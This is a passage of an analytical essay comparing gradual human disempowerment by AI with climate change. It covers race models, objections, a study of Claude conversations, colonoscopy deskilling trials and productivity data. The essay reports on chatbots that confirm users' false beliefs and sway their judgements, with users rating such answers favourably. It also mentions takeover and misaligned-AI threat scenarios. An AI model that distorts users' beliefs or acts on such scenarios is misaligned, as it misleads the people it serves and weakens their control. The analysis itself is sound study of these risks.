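### One race or many small choices

A second objection, which the essay does not raise, is that gradual disempowerment would come from many smaller choices, such as a bank letting AI approve loans or a ministry letting it draft regulations, whereas the essay's tables describe a single race between rivals. If the bank regrets its choice, it can rehire loan officers, and other banks can wait to see how it goes. These choices are repeated and partly reversible, like those the essay describes in fisheries and climate policy.

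Repetition can help because it lets players punish one another. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) first models a single round between two countries. A country gains by hurrying against a careful rival if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *A* is the payoff for coming first, *B* is the payoff for coming second, *x* is the careful country's chance of coming first, and *c* is the loss both countries bear if either hurries. For example, if *A* − *B* is 100 and *x* is 0.3, hurrying raises a country's expected payoff by 20 before subtracting *c*, so the country gains overall if *c* is 15 but loses if *c* is 25.

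In the repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint can then last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries gain more from mutual restraint in the meantime than from a mutual race. Gradual delegation to AI fits the first condition fairly well, because no single event ends the game. It is less clear that it meets the second, because handing work to AI may well be beneficial at first even if everyone does it.

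Repeated play does not always help, either. In the models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), it worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, and conditions for cooperation could appear only once the models include accumulating existential and systemic risks.

Punishing those who break an agreement is also harder when there are thousands of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that stopping people from using AI is "a way harder problem" than pausing its development. Nations, firms and individuals face competitive pressure to use it. Two governments might be able to inspect each other's largest data centres, but they could hardly inspect every office that uses AI.

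Some of the small choices are also irreversible. The bank can rehire loan officers only while some people still know how to assess a loan, and nobody can recall an AI model that the public has already downloaded. Mowshowitz warns that people could pass a point of no return well before the worst harm arrives. Climate change has irreversible effects too, but irreversibility would set AI apart if people permanently lost their means of responding.

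The payoff tables describe reasonably well a race between two states that both expect to keep control. They are much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, where the competitive pressure is real but nobody has shown that it amounts to a permanent dilemma.

### Less time to learn

The case for a wider gap doesn't depend on the tables if people lose influence quickly. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that gradual disempowerment might take 5–10 years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. These are informed guesses at best, but if they are roughly right, people would have far less time to correct their mistakes than they have had with the climate.

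*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, shows how long such corrections have taken. In 1992 Al Gore dismissed the idea of adapting to a warmer climate as "a kind of laziness", but he had changed his mind by 2008. China resisted binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit. A decade and a half later it makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. Climate policy survived both delays, though they did harm. An error that took sixteen years to correct, as Gore's did, would last longer than the entire process Todd has in mind.

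AI might speed up some of the learning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that it can improve political discussion, but they argue that there is a limit to how much many social processes can speed up. Parliaments need time to debate a law, and institutions need time to adjust to a new technology. A race would also encourage secrecy, leaving the public less to debate.

A fast loss of human influence would also give today's politicians more reason to act, so the argument from speed holds only if they recognise the loss too late to respond.

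### No cheap substitute for restraint

Cheap wind and solar power made it profitable to burn less fossil fuel. In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Jacob Steinhardt, who works on tools for evaluating AI, calls this "probably the largest driver" of lower carbon dioxide emissions. A household that switches to solar power gets the same electricity as before, so it gives up very little.

Technical progress has made restraint easier in the case of climate change, but there is no obvious equivalent for gradual disempowerment. Restraint there means keeping people in work that AI could do for less, which becomes more expensive whenever AI gets cheaper or better.

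Steinhardt hopes that cheap oversight of AI could do for AI what solar panels did for the climate. Careful evaluation is now expensive, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, often spends person-months on a single set of tests. Steinhardt expects that developers and customers would want such checks for their own reasons if automated tools made the checks cheap. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* similarly compares improved solar panels with better alignment techniques, the methods for making AI act as its developers intend.

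Both could do a lot of good against AI that misbehaves. Against gradual disempowerment they might backfire, because a company that can cheaply check its AI has less reason to keep employing people. A true counterpart to solar power would have to make people worth employing, for example through tools that let a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. The argument from the missing substitute holds only if no such tools stay useful as AI improves. That forecast is plausible, but forecasts about solar power turned out to be too pessimistic.

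### How the disanalogies combine

The full case for a wider gap is that AI weakens people's wish to act, their knowledge of the danger and their ability to respond at the same time. People gain from AI before they lose influence, so they have little wish to restrain it. They cannot measure lost influence as they can measure warming, so they don't know whether the loss has begun. Meanwhile, AI may damage the institutions through which they would respond. Solving one of these problems would not be enough. For example, a good measure of influence would achieve little if people were content with what AI gave them or if their parliament could no longer act on the result. The problems also make one another worse. People who are doing well see little need to measure what they are losing, and every year of delay gives the institutions longer to weaken. If all of this holds, the climate explanations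 understate the gap even if no state ever races another to AGI.

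## The views that the gap will be narrower for AI, or that there is no such gap

Some writers think the comparison with climate policy is too pessimistic. They accept that AI could do serious harm but expect governments to control it more easily than greenhouse gases. Others reject the comparison altogether, arguing that nobody has established that people are losing their influence to AI. On this view, a government that does not act may be making a reasonable choice.

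### Who pays and who benefits

Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes: scientific certainty, spatial reach, timing, linearity (whether the harm grows in proportion to its cause), path dependence (how far early choices constrain later ones), accountability, the capacity to respond, and cost. Ojanen finds that climate change involves a clearer conflict between generations, and concludes that it might therefore be harder to govern than AI.

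Hale argues that politics handles long problems badly partly because most of the people who would benefit from action are absent. If AI threatens people who are alive now, that reason is weaker, and politicians can appeal to voters' own interests instead of asking them to be generous to strangers. To that extent, explanations drawn from climate change would overstate the gap for AI.

Ojanen writes about AI risk in general, and the conclusion applies to gradual disempowerment only if the loss of influence comes soon enough to affect today's voters. Even then, it might not affect them equally. A retired person with savings might enjoy cheap AI services for life, while someone leaving school might find no employer who needs them. That would also be a conflict between generations, but both sides could vote.

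AI also seems to be the easier problem because of cost. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2023 that stopping climate change means spending many trillions of dollars to rebuild power generation, transport and industry, and expected AI safety measures to be trivially cheap by comparison. Red tape often delays wind farms, but it would help with AI by slowing it down. These points apply better to testing AI models than to gradual disempowerment, where restraint mainly means giving up cheap AI work. Climate policy also clearly has stronger scientific support, since no finding about the loss of human influence is as certain as the IPCC's findings on warming.

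The comparison with climate change may also lead people to underestimate AI's pace. Time can make a problem hard by creating a conflict between generations, but also by bringing the danger before anyone has organised against it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted in mid-2025 that AI would enter a cycle of improving itself within two to ten years. Climate diplomacy took eighteen years to get from the first World Climate Conference in 1979 to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and another eighteen to reach the Paris Agreement in 2015. At that rate, a loss of human influence that took ten years would be complete before governments had moved from a first conference to a first protocol.

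Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, assumes a slower process and finds reason for hope in it. A sudden AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, whereas a gradual loss of influence would give people time to study the problem as it developed and powerful AI systems to help them respond. If everyone stood to lose in absolute terms, everyone would also have a very strong reason to act.

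It is hard to rely on both arguments at once, because Ojanen's works best if the loss is fast enough to threaten current voters, and Davidson's if it is slow enough for them to learn and respond. Both could hold if the process took, say, twenty or thirty years, but not if it took five or a hundred. Ojanen still recommends precautionary measures against both climate change and the loss of human influence, since either could lock in changes that nobody can reverse.

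### A few firms instead of billions of emitters

Almost everyone burns fossil fuels or buys things made with them, but the most capable AI models come from a few companies, which depend on a few chip makers. A government that regulated those companies would not have to police every user. Davidson's reasons to expect coordination include that governments can regulate companies, that there are few large AI companies, and that only a few states lead in AI.

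The AI Futures Project draws a related comparison with finance, arguing that a government could tighten sanctions on terrorist groups more easily in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

But Davidson's argument mainly concerns whether presidents and chief executives would let themselves lose power. A few dozen people might well coordinate to protect their own position, and everyone else could still lose influence to them. Davidson accepts that risk and calls it power concentration. It is also uncertain whether those few would coordinate. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that parties who cooperate usually still have to bargain over the gains, with no clearly correct way to split them.

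Climate policy also gives some reason to doubt that concentration makes an industry easier to regulate. Coal, oil and gas had few enough producers that governments could have taxed the fuel where companies extract or import it, without following it to each car and boiler. But the producers used their money and organisation to resist. A concentrated industry is easier to inspect but also better at lobbying, so concentration helps only a government that is already willing to act.

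Open-weight models weaken the argument further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without the developer's permission. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. Controls on nuclear weapons could work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI. They regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

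Their argument is about misuse, and it applies somewhat differently to gradual disempowerment. A criminal may need only one running copy of a model, but replacing most of an economy's office workers would take a vast number of copies running all day, with the chips and electricity to run them, no matter who trained the model. Limits on chips could therefore slow mass replacement even if they failed to stop a determined attacker. But a government would then be rationing ordinary, useful computing, which is much harder to defend to voters than keeping a dangerous model from people who would misuse it. Rules for the leading developers alone would achieve less, because less capable models could also replace workers such as claims clerks.

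The small number of firms probably makes it easier to test new models and get information about them, but it helps much less with controlling how millions of employers use existing models.

### Whether people would push back

If the danger isn't real, there is no gap between awareness and action, because no action is needed. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the more limited claim that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described.

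Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. Jedlička says both accounts include only feedback loops that make things worse, as when companies that profit from AI lobby for more of it. They leave out negative feedback, he says, in which a change provokes a reaction that holds it back.

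The missing step is how people respond to AI. As it spreads, they form a view of what it is doing to them. Some of those who feel threatened organise, and their strikes, votes and protests change how companies and governments use AI. The loss of influence may then slow, reverse or take a different form in each country. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may cope with job losses better than the United States, which makes it harder to assume that disempowerment would be the same everywhere.

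People's beliefs about AI can have this effect even if they are wrong. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička notes that it matters less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whether the public blames AI for it. A society might even react to advanced AI before anyone has built it, and so prevent or redirect it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A warning about gradual disempowerment could then help prevent it.

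There is good historical evidence of such resistance, but weaker evidence that it succeeds. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, but thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won a contract with rules on its use.

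Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the screenwriters won because studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that objections lose force as people become less necessary, and they expect AI-equipped security services to be able to contain a revolt. The dispute is then largely about timing. Pushback is most likely to work in the early years, when strikes still hurt employers, but people will have lost the least then and so have the least reason to strike.

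Climate change has also produced negative feedback, including a protest movement, green parties and thousands of laws, but emissions have still reached a record. Jedlička's mechanism gives a reason to expect some response to AI, but it doesn't show that the response would be enough. He also allows that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some risks become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. His critique is a good argument against a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment, but people could still resist and lose their influence anyway.

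### What happened to the aristocracy

Groups have sometimes lost relative power without becoming worse off. The industrial revolution greatly reduced the aristocracy's influence, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, and most other people gained. Some critics of the hypothesis expect the same with AI. A growing economy could leave people richer even as their share of power fell. They could live on property, as retired people do, and the law would protect them from AI systems as it now protects each person from everyone else's far greater combined strength. On this view, relative disempowerment is a normal result of progress, and a government that lets it happen has not neglected its duties.

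David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws a different lesson from the same history. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings went from holding absolute power to being figureheads. If people in such strong positions couldn't keep them, ordinary workers have little reason to feel secure.

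The example of the kings helps Duvenaud less than it seems to. As a reader of Davidson's essay objected, Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed, and later British kings gave up power with those examples in mind. That history is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual loss that nobody resists.

The aristocracy is not a very reassuring precedent, because when aristocrats lost power, other people gained it and received most of the benefits that the objection relies on. If AI replaces human work in general, there may be no larger group of people to gain in the same way. Most of the people who lose power would also lack the land that the aristocrats had.

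Davidson argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. But because only a small fraction of people own much capital, he worries that a few people could take nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing control even though AI does what its owners want is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

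Defenders of the hypothesis replied that property is secure only while a state enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true, but it matters more to someone who cannot work. Unlike a worker who loses their savings, a pensioner who loses their pension cannot earn more and may go hungry. Ownership can also become a formality. In Britain, officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no real say over the money. One member of Kulveit's team, replying to a different critic, said that the assumption about AI rights mattered most and would fail first. If AI systems could own property, income would no longer have to end up with people.

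The objection is right that losing relative influence is not always a disaster, so defenders of the hypothesis have to show either that it would lead to absolute disempowerment or that it is bad in itself. They have argued that it could lead to absolute disempowerment because property depends on the state. This is plausible, but they have not yet demonstrated it.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more general reason to doubt that the danger is established. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it changes in the world. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI's effects also depend on how fast people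 put it to use. Companies have to build products and reorganise work around them, and in sensitive fields satisfy regulators. On this view, even very fast progress in the laboratory need not quickly displace people.

The US economy in early 2026 was compatible with this. In the Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the journalist Derek Thompson's account, in which growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. This is evidence against rapid displacement so far, but weaker evidence about later years, because Kulveit and colleagues don't predict that unemployment must rise early.

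The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in a study from around 2024, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures measure how many people use AI at all, but not how much of their judgement they hand over to it.

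The AI Futures Project expects a sudden leap in AI's abilities, so it is not really defending the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Supporters of that hypothesis can accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed, because they predict a slow handover. *AI as Normal Technology* lists concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among AI's large-scale risks. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites remarks in which Narayanan appears to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, Apple's long-time chief executive. If so, the "normal" future could include much of the delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The two sides would then differ mainly over whether people keep control of what they delegate.

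They also differ over what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

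A law that slowed the replacement of workers would be extraordinary only in taking effect before the harm was clear. It would bind the employers who replace the workers, and a parliament could pass it in the usual way. The arguments against emergency powers over AI are therefore much weaker against labour law, or against a rule that a person must sign off on certain public decisions.

The AI Futures Project objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to wait. In early March 2020, some commentators noted that COVID-19 was spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others thought such forecasts too speculative because most alarming predictions don't come true. The second group's rule was sensible in general but failed in the most important case. A speculative danger may also never arrive, and one pandemic can't show how often that happens, but it does show that a danger can be real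 before it is proven.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also dissatisfied with what governments are doing. They want much more spending on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and complain that the US government has done little about it. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides support. By their own account, AI policy has an awareness-action gap, although it concerns misuse and oversight more than lost influence.

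### Disagreement among experts

Leading AI researchers disagree far more about AI's dangers than climate scientists do about whether people are warming the planet. Jedlička places Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on a range from very optimistic to very pessimistic, and finds a similar spread among AI professionals as a whole. *Radical Optionality* describes reasonable experts as divided over when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take, which risks it will bring and how to govern it. These disagreements are about AI in general, while gradual disempowerment is a narrower hypothesis that Kulveit and colleagues proposed only in 2025.

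AI today is therefore better compared with the early decades of climate science than with climate politics in 2026. Second Thoughts dates the first recognition of climate change as a potentially serious problem to the 1950s. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as in 2023, and governments had less knowledge to act on and few affordable ways to act. It would be unfair to call their inaction the same kind of failure as inaction on climate change today.

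Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see*, contrasts forty years of climate institutions, from the IPCC to compulsory financial disclosures, with how little the world is doing about AI, and calls the difference an ethical problem. Part of the difference exists because concern about climate change is much older. At least two decades passed between the first serious concern about warming and the first World Climate Conference, so a limited response to a hypothesis from 2025 is not yet evidence of unusual neglect.

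The early response to climate change is a poor model, however. The AI Futures Project cites nuclear power, which people now wish they had started expanding decades ago, when the climate case for it was weaker. It was reasonable to be unsure then, but the delay still did harm.

AI may also never reach the later stage of broad agreement. Jedlička expects the disagreement to last, partly because so many of those involved have money at stake and partly because AI seems to intrude on what people regard as distinctively human. Experts might still be arguing when human influence is gone if the loss takes ten years, whereas a loss over fifty years leaves time to find out who is right and makes waiting less harmful.

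A government that can't tell which of these it faces could prepare without committing to one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends measures that keep options open across a wide range of outcomes, assuming that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. For gradual disempowerment, that might mean training officials who can judge AI systems and keeping enough people practised in work that AI now does. Neither step requires experts to agree that the danger is real, so their disagreement would be a poor excuse for taking neither.

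## Whether people gain before they lose

Climate change and gradual disempowerment both begin with something people want. Coal, oil and gas heated homes and ran factories for generations before many people worried about carbon dioxide. The comparison fails because losing influence to AI can itself feel like a benefit. A driver can easily tell the pleasure of driving from the discomfort of a heatwave. But someone who gladly lets an AI system choose their pension fund may enjoy the result for life, even though they lost influence by handing over the choice.

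The contrast is imperfect, because climate change also brings pleasant mild winters, and it took scientists to connect heatwaves with exhaust fumes. But floods and failed harvests make people look for a cause, whereas people who feel helped by AI have no reason to look. The contrast is strongest when people delegate their own decisions, and weakest when employers and officials delegate decisions about other people. A bank that lets AI approve loans, for example, saves money, but the applicants it turns down and the loan officers it dismisses gain nothing from this.

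Where people would be comfortable after losing influence, the gap between awareness and action is wider than the climate explanations suggest. Climate campaigners have to persuade people to give up a present benefit to avoid a future they would dislike, while campaigners against gradual disempowerment may have to ask for the same sacrifice to avoid a future people would find comfortable.

### Richer, with a smaller share

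This comfortable version is relative disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to come with strong growth that could hide the shift in economic power. Suppose, for example, that an economy triples in size over thirty years, after inflation, while the population stays the same. At the start, people direct almost all the spending, and AI systems that act with little human direction account for the rest.

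| | At the start | After thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 100 | 300 |
| Spending directed by people | 90 | 120 |
| Spending directed by AI systems | 10 | 180 |
| People's share | 90% | 40% |

People end up a third richer, but their share of the economy falls from 90% to 40%. Their spending grows by about 1% a year and the economy by about 3.7%. If both grow steadily, people on average get richer every year while their share shrinks. A government that voters judge by living standards could win every election in the period.

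People's smaller share of spending would hardly matter for many goods, such as shoes, because factories can make more of them, but it would matter for things nobody can make more of, such as land near a city. If land went to bidders in proportion to what they spend, people's share of it would fall from 90% to 40%, even though they were richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as one route from relative to absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Companies would also have less reason to care what people want once most of their revenue came from AI systems.

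This is only arithmetic, and no economy is known to be on such a path. A population that is a third richer on average can also include millions of people who have become poorer. They would have an ordinary reason to complain long before anyone calculated the human share of spending.

### Users who like being led

The most direct evidence that people can welcome a loss of control comes from their conversations with chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

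Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion. The AI may distort a user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming their belief that intelligence agencies are following them. It may distort value judgements, as when a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts its answer. Or it may distort actions, as when a user sends a romantic message exactly as the AI wrote it, although it doesn't express what they feel. The study mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next.

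To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and another graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each distortion. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, although that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The other two were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software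 development.

The finding on approval comes from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, users were more likely than average to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. When the transcript showed that users' judgements or actions had actually been distorted, they gave below-average ratings, and many of these transcripts contained regrets such as "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false, and hadn't noticed, still gave above-average ratings.

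This matches the disanalogy closely, but the ratings are imperfect evidence. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more cautious answers. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so users may have liked the AI's warmth and merely put up with its verdicts. Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the AI changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings. They also tested a preference model, which developers use to train assistants to give answers people prefer. It neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers, so training won't necessarily make these answers more common just because users approve of them.

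None of this shows that people are losing influence collectively. Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person sees their situation accurately and acts on their own values, whatever that situation is, so even a prisoner can count as empowered. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people together can still steer the economy, culture and the state. The two questions can have different answers. Workers whom AI has replaced may see their position clearly and still be unable to change it. A million people could also let AI write their love letters without the government or their employers needing them any less.

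About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where the potential for disempowerment was lowest. But programming is also paid work that AI might take over, so people could lose a lot of economic influence even where the rate on this measure is low.

Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment, but they suggest a possible link between the two, which their data do not test. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If the AI also shifts the values expressed in their joint work, more and more of the work that matters to the economy and culture will reflect values that people don't hold.

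### Whether AI help erodes skill

A person who regrets handing over a decision can take it back only if they or somebody else can still make it well. Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Sailors who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars have lost little they need. The loss is more serious if people need the skill to check the AI's work or to manage without the AI.

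Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

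The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than their rate before the tool arrived.

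Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it, though they did not test this. If they are right, this might well be another loss that went unnoticed, because a missed adenoma gives the doctor no sign at the time.

But something other than AI could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results were partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's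 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

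Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also had too few late examinations by some of the less experienced doctors to rule out a modest effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, since it rests on one before-and-after comparison.

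If the lapse is temporary, a hospital that switched off its AI could expect its doctors to recover, so the lapse would matter much less for gradual disempowerment than a permanent one. Every participant in both studies had done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the results can't show whether doctors who learn the job with AI from their first day would acquire the skill at all.

### How large the early gains are

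The contrast with climate change assumes that people gain from AI early on, but those gains are hard to find in national statistics. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, he estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or by 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. Both figures measure extra spending and leave out any improvement in productivity, and much of the gain could disappear if the boom ended.

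In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to productivity growth since 2019 (冯 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He said most firms had yet to use AI on a large scale, and some were becoming less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it and had seen no results yet. Perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to benefit, and he was optimistic that others would follow.

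Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity, and that the recent improvement in US productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

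Low early figures don't prove that the benefits will stay small. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that in 1998, when a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

The evidence from trials of AI tutors is also mixed. In Sierra Leone, researchers asked teachers to use Google's Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covers 1,763 pupils, reports that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with Gemini than in the others. That is a large effect for eight weeks, but Google was testing its own product.

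In 18 schools in Tennessee, pupils gained much less from Khanmigo, an AI tutor designed to coach them without giving away answers. Oreopoulos and Low report in *One Click Away* (2026) that scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from the same exercises without AI. This is likely in part because the pupils seldom used the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials with younger children learning to read. Nearly half of the children left to use an AI platform on their own never used it, even though the school had set time aside. Having a human tutor sit beside the children added only one to four minutes of use a week.

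These results count against the idea that people automatically adopt AI because it helps them. The children who ignored their tutor did not benefit from it, but they also gave up no influence.

Someone who saves an hour by delegating a report to AI feels the gain whether or not GDP rises. Fortune (2026) reports that output per hour has risen in the United States while the efficiency of the whole economy has barely improved, and that Federal Reserve researchers take this to mean individual employees are working faster without the workforce as a whole becoming more efficient. If so, people could feel helped well before the country is noticeably richer.

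Some gains are also well established. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Most patients would rightly want to keep these benefits.

In another trial in the same review, physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and written cases are easier to diagnose than real patients. But if an AI does better alone than with a doctor, a hospital has a reason to remove the doctor, and patients may well welcome the change.

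People gain early from AI in particular tasks, and that is enough to make them hand those tasks over. But the economic data so far don't support the stronger idea that general prosperity will keep the public content while its share of influence shrinks. The early financial gains have also gone disproportionately to shareholders. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Someone who owns no shares and can't find a first job has not gained before losing, and so has little reason to wait before objecting.

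### Whether visible costs lead to action on lost influence

AI is already harming some people in ways they can see. Carollo and colleagues find signs that it is affecting workers early in their careers and a few narrow occupations, although the effect on jobs overall is small and most of the change probably lies ahead. They also find that demand from data centres has driven up the price of memory chips, which together with more expensive software has raised overall inflation. Furman adds that the extra spending on AI pushes up interest rates, which makes it harder to finance new housing. Electricity bills are another grievance, since data centres need a lot of power and other customers may have to share the cost of new power stations and lines. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes the opposition to data centres in the United States as heated.

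If AI's harms come early enough, people might restrain it before they have lost much influence, and this difference from climate change would matter less. Whether they do depends on the remedy they ask for. For example, a household angry about its electricity bill wants a lower bill. A regulator can provide one by making data centres pay for their own power supply. The household then has no further complaint, and companies use as much AI as before.

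People could see and smell the smoke from coal-fired power stations, and governments made the stations filter it. The filters remove most of the soot and sulphur but let the carbon dioxide through, so voters got cleaner air while the stations kept warming the climate.

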